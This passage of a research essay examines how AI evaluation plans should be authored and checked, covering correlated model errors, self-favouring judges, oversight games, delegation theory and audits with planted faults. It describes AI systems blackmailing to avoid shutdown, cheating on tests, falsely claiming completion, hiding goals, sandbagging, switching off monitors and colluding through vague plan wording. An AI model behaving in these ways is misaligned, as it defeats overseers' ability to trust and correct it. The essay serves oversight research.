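These figures are evidence against relying on a fresh session with a differently worded request, because changing the model made much more difference than changing the prompt. With five programs from one model, the share fell to 24%. The choice of models also matters, since the least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% with three programs.

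Solutions that looked different often failed for the same reason. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Two evaluation plans could likewise differ in tasks, sample sizes and wording but both overlook the monitor.

Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they used contest problems, which have one correct behaviour, unlike evaluation plans. They argue that errors are most likely to be independent on such clear problems, so vaguer work should produce more shared errors. That seems likely where two authors have to fill the same gap in a request, but nobody has measured it for evaluation plans.

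### Wrong answers in common

Kim and colleagues studied shared errors in a much larger set of models. Their data included 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the second leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the first leaderboard, where questions usually had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. These rates are not values of r, because r also depends on how often both models fail on the same question.

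Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the second leaderboard, where agreement rose by about 5.5 points if one model was a standard deviation more accurate, and rose further if both were accurate. On this evidence, a company that chooses two highly accurate models from different developers may get less independence than it expects.

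Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite: stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because two accurate models that give the true answer to a mislabelled question are scored as making the same mistake. It is unsettled whether better models will be more or less independent of each other.

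### Review by another developer's model

Xiang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model from another developer makes a better reviewer. They gave 116 medium and hard programming problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One model wrote a draft program. Then either a fresh run of the same model or the other model read the problem and the draft and returned a final program. The reviewer could not run any code. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the draft and the final program were correct.

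| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts correct before review | Correct after review | Flawed drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

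A model from a different developer was not reliably better at finding mistakes. Claude repaired five more of GPT-5.5's flawed drafts than GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's than Claude did. This pattern is consistent with a simpler explanation, that stronger models are better reviewers, but Xiang and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of using a different developer's model. They cite Olausson and colleagues, who also found the largest gains when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's code.

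A fresh run of the same model did better as a reviewer than the results on voting might suggest. GPT-5.5 repaired almost two thirds of its own flawed drafts. Some errors are slips that any second reading will catch, so even the same model is worth using as a reviewer for these. One repair in the study, for example, consisted of removing formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the answer.

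Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases by hand and had the impression that GPT-5.5, when unsure, tended to abandon the draft's approach and start again. They did not measure how often this happened. In one case, it replaced a sound way of keeping a list in order with a method that failed. GPT-5.5 was free to return the draft unchanged, but its instructions did not require it to decide first whether any change was needed, which may have encouraged rewriting. A company could avoid the problem by letting the second model object to parts of a plan but not rewrite it. The plan's author would then answer each objection, and the record would show what changed and why.

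In this experiment, hidden tests showed whether a change was a repair or a mistake. An evaluation plan has no answer key, so a reviewer might replace a good measure with a poor one without anyone noticing.

### Separate roles in Prism

Splitting a job among several agents does not necessarily produce independent judgements. Prism, a tool released in 2026, automates research on safety evaluations by changing small details of a test and comparing how a model behaves. It runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and splits the work among four roles. An Orchestrator chooses the hypotheses, an Explorer finds the details to change, an Executor runs the tests, and an Analyst reads the records.

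Each agent's role limits the information it receives. The Executor reports only whether the runs worked, so the Orchestrator does not get the results from it. The Analyst receives a neutral description of the topic without the hypothesis, and groups of runs with labels such as A and B. A model from a different developer checks the programs the Analyst uses to classify behaviour.

In one investigation, Prism examined a test in which a model reads company emails, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and could blackmail him over an affair. The test's scorer counted blackmail only if the model emailed the executive himself and used the word "blackmail" or "leverage". When the Orchestrator removed three instructions from the prompt, the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 78% to 26%. But the share of runs in which the model used the affair as leverage in any way fell only from 96% to 90%, a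 difference that could be due to chance. After the change, the model more often told a friendly colleague about the affair, who could then put pressure on the executive.

A company that relied on the original scorer would have thought the new prompt was much safer. Prism's divided roles helped show that the scorer was lenient, but the full comparison with it came only after a person asked for one.

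The agents were still far from independent. The Orchestrator wrote the Analyst's instructions, and in one round it asked whether the model used the secret and how directly. Those were the two outcomes in the Orchestrator's hypothesis, although it did not tell the Analyst which result it expected. The same instructions listed the folders of records as "placebo", "treatment" and "control", which may have undone some of the blinding.

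If a planning agent ran on the same model as the executing agent and took instructions from the same Orchestrator, it would be no more independent than a fresh session of that model, even if the company called the arrangement separation of duties. It might know less about the results than the executing agent, but it would have the same idea of what counts as harmful.

### Models that judge their own work

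Instead of writing the plan, a second model may approve it or score the logs. If it is related to the model whose work it judges, it may be biased in that model's favour. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them, and that models better at recognising them showed more bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce the bias through the style of the answers and the data used in later training. If style and training data contribute to the bias, two models from one developer could favour each other's work because they write alike.

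More recent work suggests that earlier studies overstated how much models favour their own answers. A model that chooses its own wrong answer over a better one may be biased, or the question may be too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it was not favouring itself. The paper applied this check to 16 models and nine datasets from four earlier studies, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

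On one set of open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1% of its vote on average, but only 6.8 percentage points of this remained after the correction. For Gemma-2-9B, 22.9 points remained. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the three smallest models showed no self-preference, but self-preference was 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The Qwen2.5 results cover one family on one dataset, and a panel of other models decided which answers were better, but they are a reason not to assume that more capable judges will be fairer.

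The same bias could distort the figures a developer publishes about itself, for example if it used its own models to estimate how much of its research those models led.

The ratings might be accurate, but the raters could give too much credit because they recognised the style of the work or had the same idea of what leading a project involves. If the same raters overrated the work equally every month, the ratings would be too high, but any increase would still be real. If newer, more generous models made the later ratings, some of the increase would come from the change of raters. The company could test this by having people and another developer's model rate a random sample of the same work.

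### Favour without communication

Two related models could help each other without communicating or intending to. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer or family. When it had chosen the same wrong answer as the model it was grading, it marked that answer correct.

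The same could happen in the running example if the plan author and the coding agent both learned in training to treat switching off a noisy monitor as acceptable. Blocking messages between the two would not prevent this. Choosing a plan author from another developer should reduce the problem but probably not remove it, because models from different companies also share errors.

The plan author and the executing agent could also conceivably cooperate on purpose. Suppose they are copies of one model that is disposed to help the coding agent pass. The plan author could define a harmful action as one with "significant consequences", expecting the executing agent to interpret the phrase in the coding agent's favor. The executing agent could guess why the wording was vague, since it would have written the same thing. They could coordinate through the plan itself, without a private channel. A model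 from another developer would have less reason to cooperate and would find it harder to predict how the executing agent would interpret the plan.

None of these experiments tested deliberate cooperation, and results on shared errors provide little evidence about it. But researchers could adapt the method of Roytburg and colleagues to look for favouritism in plans. They would take two coding agents with the same known rate of harmful actions, one built on the model that writes the plans and one on another developer's model. The planning model would write a plan to test each agent, and the researchers would calculate how often each plan passes the agent it was written for. Repeating the requests with the agents' names swapped would show whether the name alone makes a plan more lenient. If a difference stayed with the agent after the swap, that would suggest that the agent and the planning model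 share blind spots.

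## When the plan's author knows less than the AI that runs it

A plan author from outside, whether a person or another developer's model, may know much less about coding agents than the AI that runs the test. The executing agent may have read the logs of thousands of runs, and the author may have read a few dozen. Keeping the two roles separate then gives the design of the test to the party that understands it less. In the running example, this could go wrong in several ways:

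- The author picks an invalid measure. Suppose the plan counts the runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. A coding agent that switches the monitor off will then look safe.
- The author misses a failure mode. The coding agent might schedule a script to copy passwords an hour after its job ends, and an author who has never seen this will stop logging when the job does.
- The author sets the threshold more or less at random, perhaps choosing 1% because it is a round number.
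- The author leaves a loophole. If the plan excludes every run in which the test machine fails, it also excludes those in which the coding agent crashed the machine by deleting system files. An executing agent that wants a pass could use the same clause to drop other bad runs.

A threshold picked at random will be too strict about as often as it is too lenient. The author's other mistakes mostly favour the system under test, because the test does not count harm the author did not think of.

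Even an experienced author's knowledge can become outdated. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. They also expect some of the harder failures to appear only when an agent works for days.

Expertise also helps only if somebody uses it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight, such as expertise, staff and monitoring tools, from the oversight it achieves, which can fall short because of cost or negligence. If a company's good specialist spends only ten minutes on the plan, the company may do no better than one with no specialist.

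### Crisp and fuzzy judgements

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without any intent to deceive. The paper considers a programme in which each generation of AI does the research meant to show that the next generation is safe, until the systems are far more capable than people. That is a larger subject than a plan for one coding agent, but much of the argument applies to any safety test.

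Research tasks can be placed on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are troublesome when human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

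An evaluation plan involves both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Calculating a confidence interval and checking whether a command deleted a file are crisp. Before the test, the plan's author also has the fuzzy task of deciding whether 300 programming jobs with planted shortcuts will show how the coding agent will behave on a customer's own code.

The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can safely measure the property that matters most, because that would mean releasing a possibly dangerous system to see what it does. Evaluators have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.
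2. Somebody has to judge what a good result on a proxy shows about the real system. This is a fuzzy task, and human judgement of it is unreliable.
3. Training AI agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here the first clear sign of a mistake may be the harm done by a released system.

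Bowkis and colleagues add that pieces of evidence can fail together, just as two models can, even when each piece is sound. If ten independent tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous system, the system will pass all ten about once in ten million times. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that would make them pass the system, its chance of passing all ten is at least 5%.

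Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to expect that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones. An agent may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. People now define most of the measures, and agents try to improve their scores on them. Bowkis and colleagues expect that once agents define the measures too, hidden flaws in those measures will spread to all the research that relies on them. Similarly, a company could reuse one flawed list of harmful actions for every release.

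The evidence for these last claims is thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. But they concede that many such errors are relatively easy to catch today. The figures show that agents make errors under pressure, but not that reviewers miss them.

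### Replies to the argument

Chen and colleagues answer that their own study used an objective benchmark to determine whether a fix worked, so the result did not depend on a fallible human judge. That is true of the scoring, but people had first decided which benchmarks represented deception or sycophancy, a less objective step. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

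Two other replies appear under *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a forum post that began as a note to the UK institute's alignment team. The post makes a similar case to that of Bowkis and colleagues, comparing the problem to a drug trial in which the doctor learns that the drug has failed when the patient dies. One commenter replies that people also find alignment research difficult without a measurable goal. This doesn't weaken the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, who say themselves that human research contains the same kinds of error. But it does mean that we can't presume a human author will choose a valid measure. The human author still has the advantage that other people may find her mistakes more easily.

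The other reply is that AI has improved in small steps from one model to the next, so an overseer need not be far behind the model it oversees. This is reassuring about any single step, but mistakes can accumulate over many. If each of ten generations has a 95% chance of judging the next one correctly, all ten judgements are correct only about 60% of the time.

The coding agent is an easier case than the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues. After a release, the company can count the deleted files that customers report and compare the number with the test result. If the measure was poor, the company can improve the next plan. It cannot learn this way about actions that the coding agent hides, or about harm so serious that it must not happen even once.

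Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem with tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot. Writing an evaluation plan would be a good task for this. Non-experts could write plans with and without an AI's help, and experts could then rate the validity of the measures in each plan.

### Oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, in each of which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it:

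- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite answers to a question and has to pick the correct one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program, and another inspects the program for anything suspicious.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to contain it, while a third model narrates what happens.

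Each model received two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Houdini's rating is H and the Guard's is G, the Guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a general measure of ability based on people's votes for the better of two answers.

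General ability helped the two sides unequally. In Mafia, it improved the villagers more than the killer. In Debate and Wargames, the Guards improved with general ability and the Houdinis hardly did. Backdoor Code was the only game where the Houdinis gained more, because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. They were no better at getting a working backdoor past the inspector.

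Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the chance of overseeing a model 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed oversight in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They used the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
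| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are projections from fitted lines, and the games are simple. The Houdinis were also prompted to play their part, so we can infer little from the results about an executing agent that isn't trying to evade the plan. On the other hand, a Guard in Mafia can respond to what the killer says, whereas a registered plan's author has to commit to it before the executing agent begins.

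The difference between the games may be the most useful result for a plan's author. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight that favour the overseer when both sides are equally able, and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the side being overseen. A less capable author could follow this advice by measuring things that are easy to verify. For example, checking a record of every file before and after a run takes little skill, but checking the coding agent's explanation of why it deleted a file may take a lot.

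### When Claude Sonnet 5 trained a stronger model

Weaker supervisors have had some success when the gap in ability is small. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that weaker models were more helpful in training stronger ones when the two were close in size. For instance, a teacher with 7 billion parameters improved a student of the same size more than a teacher with 1.5 billion did.

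Chen and colleagues tried something similar with two of Anthropic's models. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training on good behaviour, but not most of the training Anthropic normally gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not invent training methods.

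In about 60 hours, the AI tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples, while the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The AI's best solution scored 65% in behavioural audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

The capability gap here was only two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score (156 for Sonnet 5 and 158 for the early Opus 4.8). The experiment suggests that a model can help correct one slightly ahead of it, but doesn't show whether this holds at a gap of 20 points. Some of the 65% may have come from the checkpoint's earlier training.

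People again chose how to measure success. They selected the audits and ruled out any solution that made one of the ten behaviours significantly worse, led the model to refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested. So Sonnet 5 did not have to decide what would be a valid test of a stronger model, which is a decision that a less capable plan author has to make.

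### Knowing what to look for

A less capable author may lack only a piece of information. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors. In the setting with the clearest warning sign, a 20-line program could have given the right answer every time, but the models averaged 60.9% accuracy and the best reached 70%. More capable models were not noticeably better, although a sample of nine would reveal only a large difference. When the researchers told the models what to compare, accuracy rose to between 99.7% and 100%.

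The same could be true of an engineer who leaves the delayed script out of her plan. She may be able to test for it once somebody mentions it. The executing agent is well placed to mention it, since it has seen more logs than anyone else. But if it is biased in the coding agent's favor, it may share only some of the relevant information, or recommend a threshold that is a little too generous.

### The economics of delegation

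Economists have studied this choice since Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis in the 1970s, which *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes as the usual starting point of the theory. In this theory, a principal has to make a decision, and an agent knows more about it but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent for honest advice, so she has to decide how much freedom to allow the agent.

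In the simplest version, the decision is a single number, which for an evaluation plan could be the pass threshold. The scale runs from 0, the strictest threshold anyone could defend, to 1, the most lenient. The right threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The executing agent knows where it is, but the plan's author does not. The agent prefers a threshold more lenient than the right one by an amount b, its bias. The loss is the square of the distance between the registered threshold and the right one.

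An author who ignores the agent does best to register a threshold of 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the agent choose, it always registers a threshold that is too lenient by b, so her loss is b². With a bias of b = 0.2, her loss is 0.040, about half as much.

She can do better still by letting the agent choose any threshold up to a cap of 1 − b. When the right threshold is below 1 − 2b, the agent gets its preferred threshold and the loss is b². When the right threshold is higher, the agent registers the cap, which is anywhere from b too lenient to b too strict, and the average loss is b²/3. The second case has probability 2b, so the overall loss is

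(1 − 2b)·b² + 2b·(b²/3) = b² − (4/3)b³.

With a bias of 0.2, this is 0.029.

The author could also ask the agent for advice and keep the decision. But she would correct for its bias, and the agent would expect the correction and exaggerate. With a bias of 0.2, it can credibly tell her only whether the right threshold is above or below 0.1. She would then register 0.55 if it is above and 0.05 if it is below, with an average loss of 0.061. In his 2002 paper *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Wouter Dessein argued more generally that handing over a decision is better than asking for advice when the bias is small compared with the uncertainty.

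| Bias b | Author fixes 0.5 | Agent advises, author decides | Agent decides freely | Agent decides below a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

### The case for letting the executing agent write the plan

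In the table, an informed agent with complete freedom chooses a better threshold than an author who knows nothing, until the agent's bias reaches about 0.29. This supports letting the agent that runs the evaluation write the plan, even if it is somewhat biased. At a bias of 0.1, the cap hardly improves on complete freedom, so a company that expects its agent to be only slightly generous gains little by restricting it.

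Some evidence from real agents supports this. In one experiment, agents replaced a measure that had become too easy with harder ones of their own. In another study, people set a check so lax that it missed drops of ten points. Chen and colleagues also gave agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores, so the human guidance made no clear difference, though that experiment was about how to train a model rather than how to evaluate one.

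A weak plan written by an independent author can also do harm. If it fails a safe coding agent, the company may keep an older and worse version in service. If it passes an unsafe one, people may trust the result too much because the plan's author was independent.

Nobody has measured the bias of an AI that writes evaluation plans, and this case fails if the bias is large. Also, in the model the agent knows the right threshold, whereas Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to be wrong in ways that neither the agents nor their reviewers notice. Suppose the agent's estimate of the right threshold has a random error with standard deviation s. If the agent has complete freedom, the mean squared error of its choice is b² + s², where b is its bias. With a bias of 0.2, the agent's choice is worse than the author's blind guess of 0.5 once s exceeds about 0.21. Even with no bias, it is worse once s exceeds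 0.29.

### Setting a cap without knowing the bias

The best cap depends on the bias, which the author may not know. If she thinks the bias is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but the bias is really 0.4, the loss is 0.102, which is worse than fixing the threshold at 0.5. If she instead thinks the bias is 0.4 and sets the cap at 0.6, but the bias is really 0.1, the loss is only 0.027. An author who is unsure should therefore assume a large bias.

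She can also avoid the question by using the threshold she would have fixed as the cap. The agent will choose a stricter threshold only when the one it prefers is below the cap. Because its preferred threshold is still more lenient than the right one, it then lies between the right threshold and the cap, so it is closer to the right one than the cap is. In every other case the agent registers the cap, which gives the same result as if the author had fixed it. With a cap of 0.5, the loss is 0.056 at a bias of 0.2 and 0.079 at a bias of 0.4. So an author who was going to register "at most 1 harmful run in 500" loses nothing in this model by letting the executing agent propose something stricter.

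The calculations so far assume that the author knows how likely each threshold is to be right. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an author who does not know this and wants to limit her worst-case loss. It proves that no fixed set of permitted choices can then bring that loss below the smaller of b² and 1/4. If the bias b is below 0.5, a cap is no longer better by this standard than letting the AI choose any threshold. If the bias is larger, the author should fix the threshold herself.

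An author who draws the limits at random can do somewhat better. With a bias of 0.5, for example, she could fix the threshold at 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the agent choose anything between 0.5 and 1. This reduces the worst-case expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. The best rule of this kind gives the agent a strict default, forbids slightly more lenient thresholds, and sometimes permits a range of much more lenient ones. This works because the agent would choose a slightly more lenient threshold even when the default is nearly right, but a much more lenient one only when the right threshold is much higher. The rule lowers the loss to about 0.17 at a bias of 0.5, but only from 0.040 to 0.039 at a bias of 0.2. He and colleagues also show that an author who knows only an upper limit on the bias can use the rule designed for that limit.

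### When a cap does not help

An agent that wants a pass regardless of the truth will always register the most lenient threshold it can. The cap then becomes a fixed threshold, and the author learns nothing from the agent. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for any agent whose preferences do not depend on the facts. It studies a different arrangement, in which the agent makes a proposal and the principal either accepts it or takes an outside option. For the coding agent, the outside option could be a strict standard plan. The executing agent would then have a reason to propose something the safety committee could accept.

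Combining decisions can also help when the bias is large. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), giving the agent freedom over a single decision doesn't help the principal once the bias reaches 0.5, but with two decisions the principal can fix their sum and let the agent choose the difference. Suppose the plan needs one threshold for deleted files and another for disabled monitors, and the agent wants both to be more lenient by the same amount. Fixing the sum prevents this, so the agent does best by dividing the total according to what it knows. When the two right thresholds are independent, this cuts the combined loss from 1/6 to 1/12, however large the bias. The method fails if the agent cares more about one threshold than the other. For example, an agent that regards disabling a noisy monitor as good practice would give most of the allowance to monitors.

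A cap also works only as well as the author understands the scale. If she misjudges what is feasible and sets the cap at 0.3, the loss with a bias of 0.2 is 0.121, almost the same as the 0.123 she would get by fixing the threshold at 0.3.

The more serious difficulty is that most of a plan is not numerical. An author can see that 2% is more lenient than 1%, but two lists of harmful actions may have no obvious order. She also can't require the plan to cover delayed scripts if she doesn't know that coding agents write them. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* describes an earlier result that finding the best set of permitted choices is computationally hard in general, although under certain conditions a simple threshold rule comes within a factor of two of the best one.

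### Proposals within limits

In the running example, the safety committee could set limits on the parts of the plan it understands and invite the executing agent to improve on them.

| Part of the plan | What the committee sets | What the executing agent may propose |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The pool of jobs and the random draw | Further groups of jobs, each with its own result |
| Harmful actions | A minimum list | Additions to the list |
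| Pass threshold | At most a 5% chance of passing a system with a 1% rate of harm | Any number of runs and any threshold that meet this condition |
| Time per job | A minimum | A longer limit |
| Logging | Every command and file change during the run | Logging for longer, or of more systems |

The committee could accept these proposals with little scrutiny, because each makes the test stricter or stays within a limit the committee has already calculated. It should be more careful with proposals that only appear to make the test stricter. Adding short jobs, for example, can lower the measured rate of harm. If the coding agent does harm in 3% of the original jobs and 0.2% of an equal number of added short ones, the overall rate is 1.6%, so each added group needs its own result. Adding an item to the list of harmful actions can also make the test easier if the plan compares the coding agent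 with its predecessor and the predecessor took that action more often.

Sometimes the executing agent will ask to relax a limit, and it may be right. For example, the minimum list might include a command that is harmless in the company's current software. The committee could require a written reason and keep the original limit unless it finds the reason convincing. Some good proposals will fail because nobody on the committee can follow them. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about training on approval is a reason to accept these failures, since an agent trained to satisfy reviewers may be most persuasive where the reviewers understand least. The committee should also cap the number of these requests so that it has time to read them.

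This arrangement does not require the agent to disclose what it knows. If the agent doesn't mention delayed scripts, the committee would have to learn about them from another source. For example, the committee could ask another developer's model which harmful actions the list would miss.

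## Testing a plan for leniency before it is fixed

A safety committee that knows less than the executing agent can still check whether the agent's draft plan is lenient by trying it on systems whose safety is already known, some safe and some unsafe. If the plan rates the unsafe systems as safe, it is too lenient.

### Faulty and sound copies

A planted fault is a bad behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model so that they know what a good test should find. Suppose an outside body makes 20 sound copies of the coding agent and 20 faulty ones, five with each of four planted faults. Each faulty copy does something harmful in about 3% of runs, and each sound copy in about 0.2%. The outside body keeps the labels secret while the committee tests all 40 copies under the draft plan, which allows no harmful actions in 300 runs. The results might look like this.

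| Copies | Number | Passed by the draft plan |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files outside the assignment | 5 | 0 |
| Switch off a monitor | 5 | 0 |
| Copy passwords during the job | 5 | 0 |
| Schedule a script that copies passwords an hour later | 5 | 5 |
| Sound | 20 | 11 |

The plan passes 5 of the 20 faulty copies, so its estimated leniency is 25%. The binomial formula alone would have given an estimate near zero, because it doesn't account for this draft missing delayed scripts when it stops logging at the end of the job. Somebody had to think of testing for delayed scripts, but it didn't have to be the plan's author or the committee.

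Copies with the same fault tend to pass or fail together, so the 20 faulty copies are not independent. With n copies, m of each kind and a correlation of ρ within each kind, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Here the copies of each kind always agree, so ρ is 1 and the 20 copies count as only four. The 95% confidence interval for the leniency therefore runs from 5% to 70%, compared with 11% to 47% if the copies were independent. The average also depends on which faults the outside body chose, so the committee learns more from seeing which kind passed than from the average. It can then extend the logging and try again.

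Without the sound copies, a plan that failed everything would look perfect. This draft passes 55% of the sound copies, as expected from the binomial formula, with an interval from 34% to 74%.

This check takes many more runs than the test itself, since the 40 copies need 12,000 runs to check a test of 300. To show with 95% confidence that leniency is below 5%, the committee would need 59 independent faulty copies, none of which passed. Some developers may already have suitable models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends training deliberately misaligned models to test whether a company's monitoring detects them, and reports that Anthropic does this.

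### Keeping the faults secret

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a blinded trial of this sort, although it tested an AI auditor rather than a plan. The researchers trained eight models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one flaw planted in each, such as predicting too low a risk for one group of patients. A program chose the flaws at random, and the researchers recorded them before any audit began. GPT-6 Astra then examined each of the 32 models three times, seeing only their predictions.

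Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so Liu and Yang calculated the interval as if they had 24 observations, which gave 80% to 99%. Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model.

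Liu and Yang wrote a program that found all 24 flaws, but they knew which three kinds of flaw to look for. An executing agent that knew the planted faults could likewise write a plan that catches those and little else. The committee should therefore keep the faulty copies away from the agent and plant new faults after each revision.

Before the first audit, Liu and Yang also found that error messages from the auditor's tool would have exposed the code containing the flaw, making the auditor look better than it was. They replaced one planted flaw because it had almost no effect, which would have made the auditor look worse than it was.

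Some of the sound copies should have harmless quirks, because otherwise a plan that flags anything unusual will seem to work well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models. Some hid their abilities during tests, while others were sound but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, a second team wrongly flagged all three sound models and missed one of the faulty ones. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate error rates.

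### The 2025 hidden-objective audits

The best-known planted fault comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. The researchers invented 52 possible errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One error was giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 errors through made-up documents and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

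The model went on to exploit the other five. This suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, since nothing else linked the 52 behaviours. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the hidden aim, and a single researcher on the fastest team did so in 90 minutes. The fourth team was the only one without access to the training data.

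The planted fault resembled the natural faults people fear in that it was a general aim with many different symptoms, and the model concealed it. But a small part of the training data explained the whole fault, and Anthropic warns that a natural fault may not be traceable in this way. The teams could also follow clues as they found them, which a fixed plan does not allow. This model would probably have passed under a plan that relied on questions about its aims. It would probably also have passed under one based on a count of dangerous answers, because symptoms such as adding chocolate to an omelette are not dangerous.

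### When a planted fault is too easy to find

The way researchers plant a fault can change how lenient a plan looks. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator try to name the behaviour. With its best tool, the investigator succeeded in 58% of runs overall. Its success rate was about 85% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, which implies about 31% on models that had learned it from example conversations. A company could make a weak plan look strong by planting only faults that are easy to find, so someone else should make the copies with planted faults.

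Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that show it was altered. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes tests on some of the smaller AuditBench models, whose training documents were about a fictional AI system. Of 18,584 answers, 15.2% mentioned the fictional system or its developer, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. A plan might catch such a model because of these mentions and miss the same kind of fault when it arises naturally.

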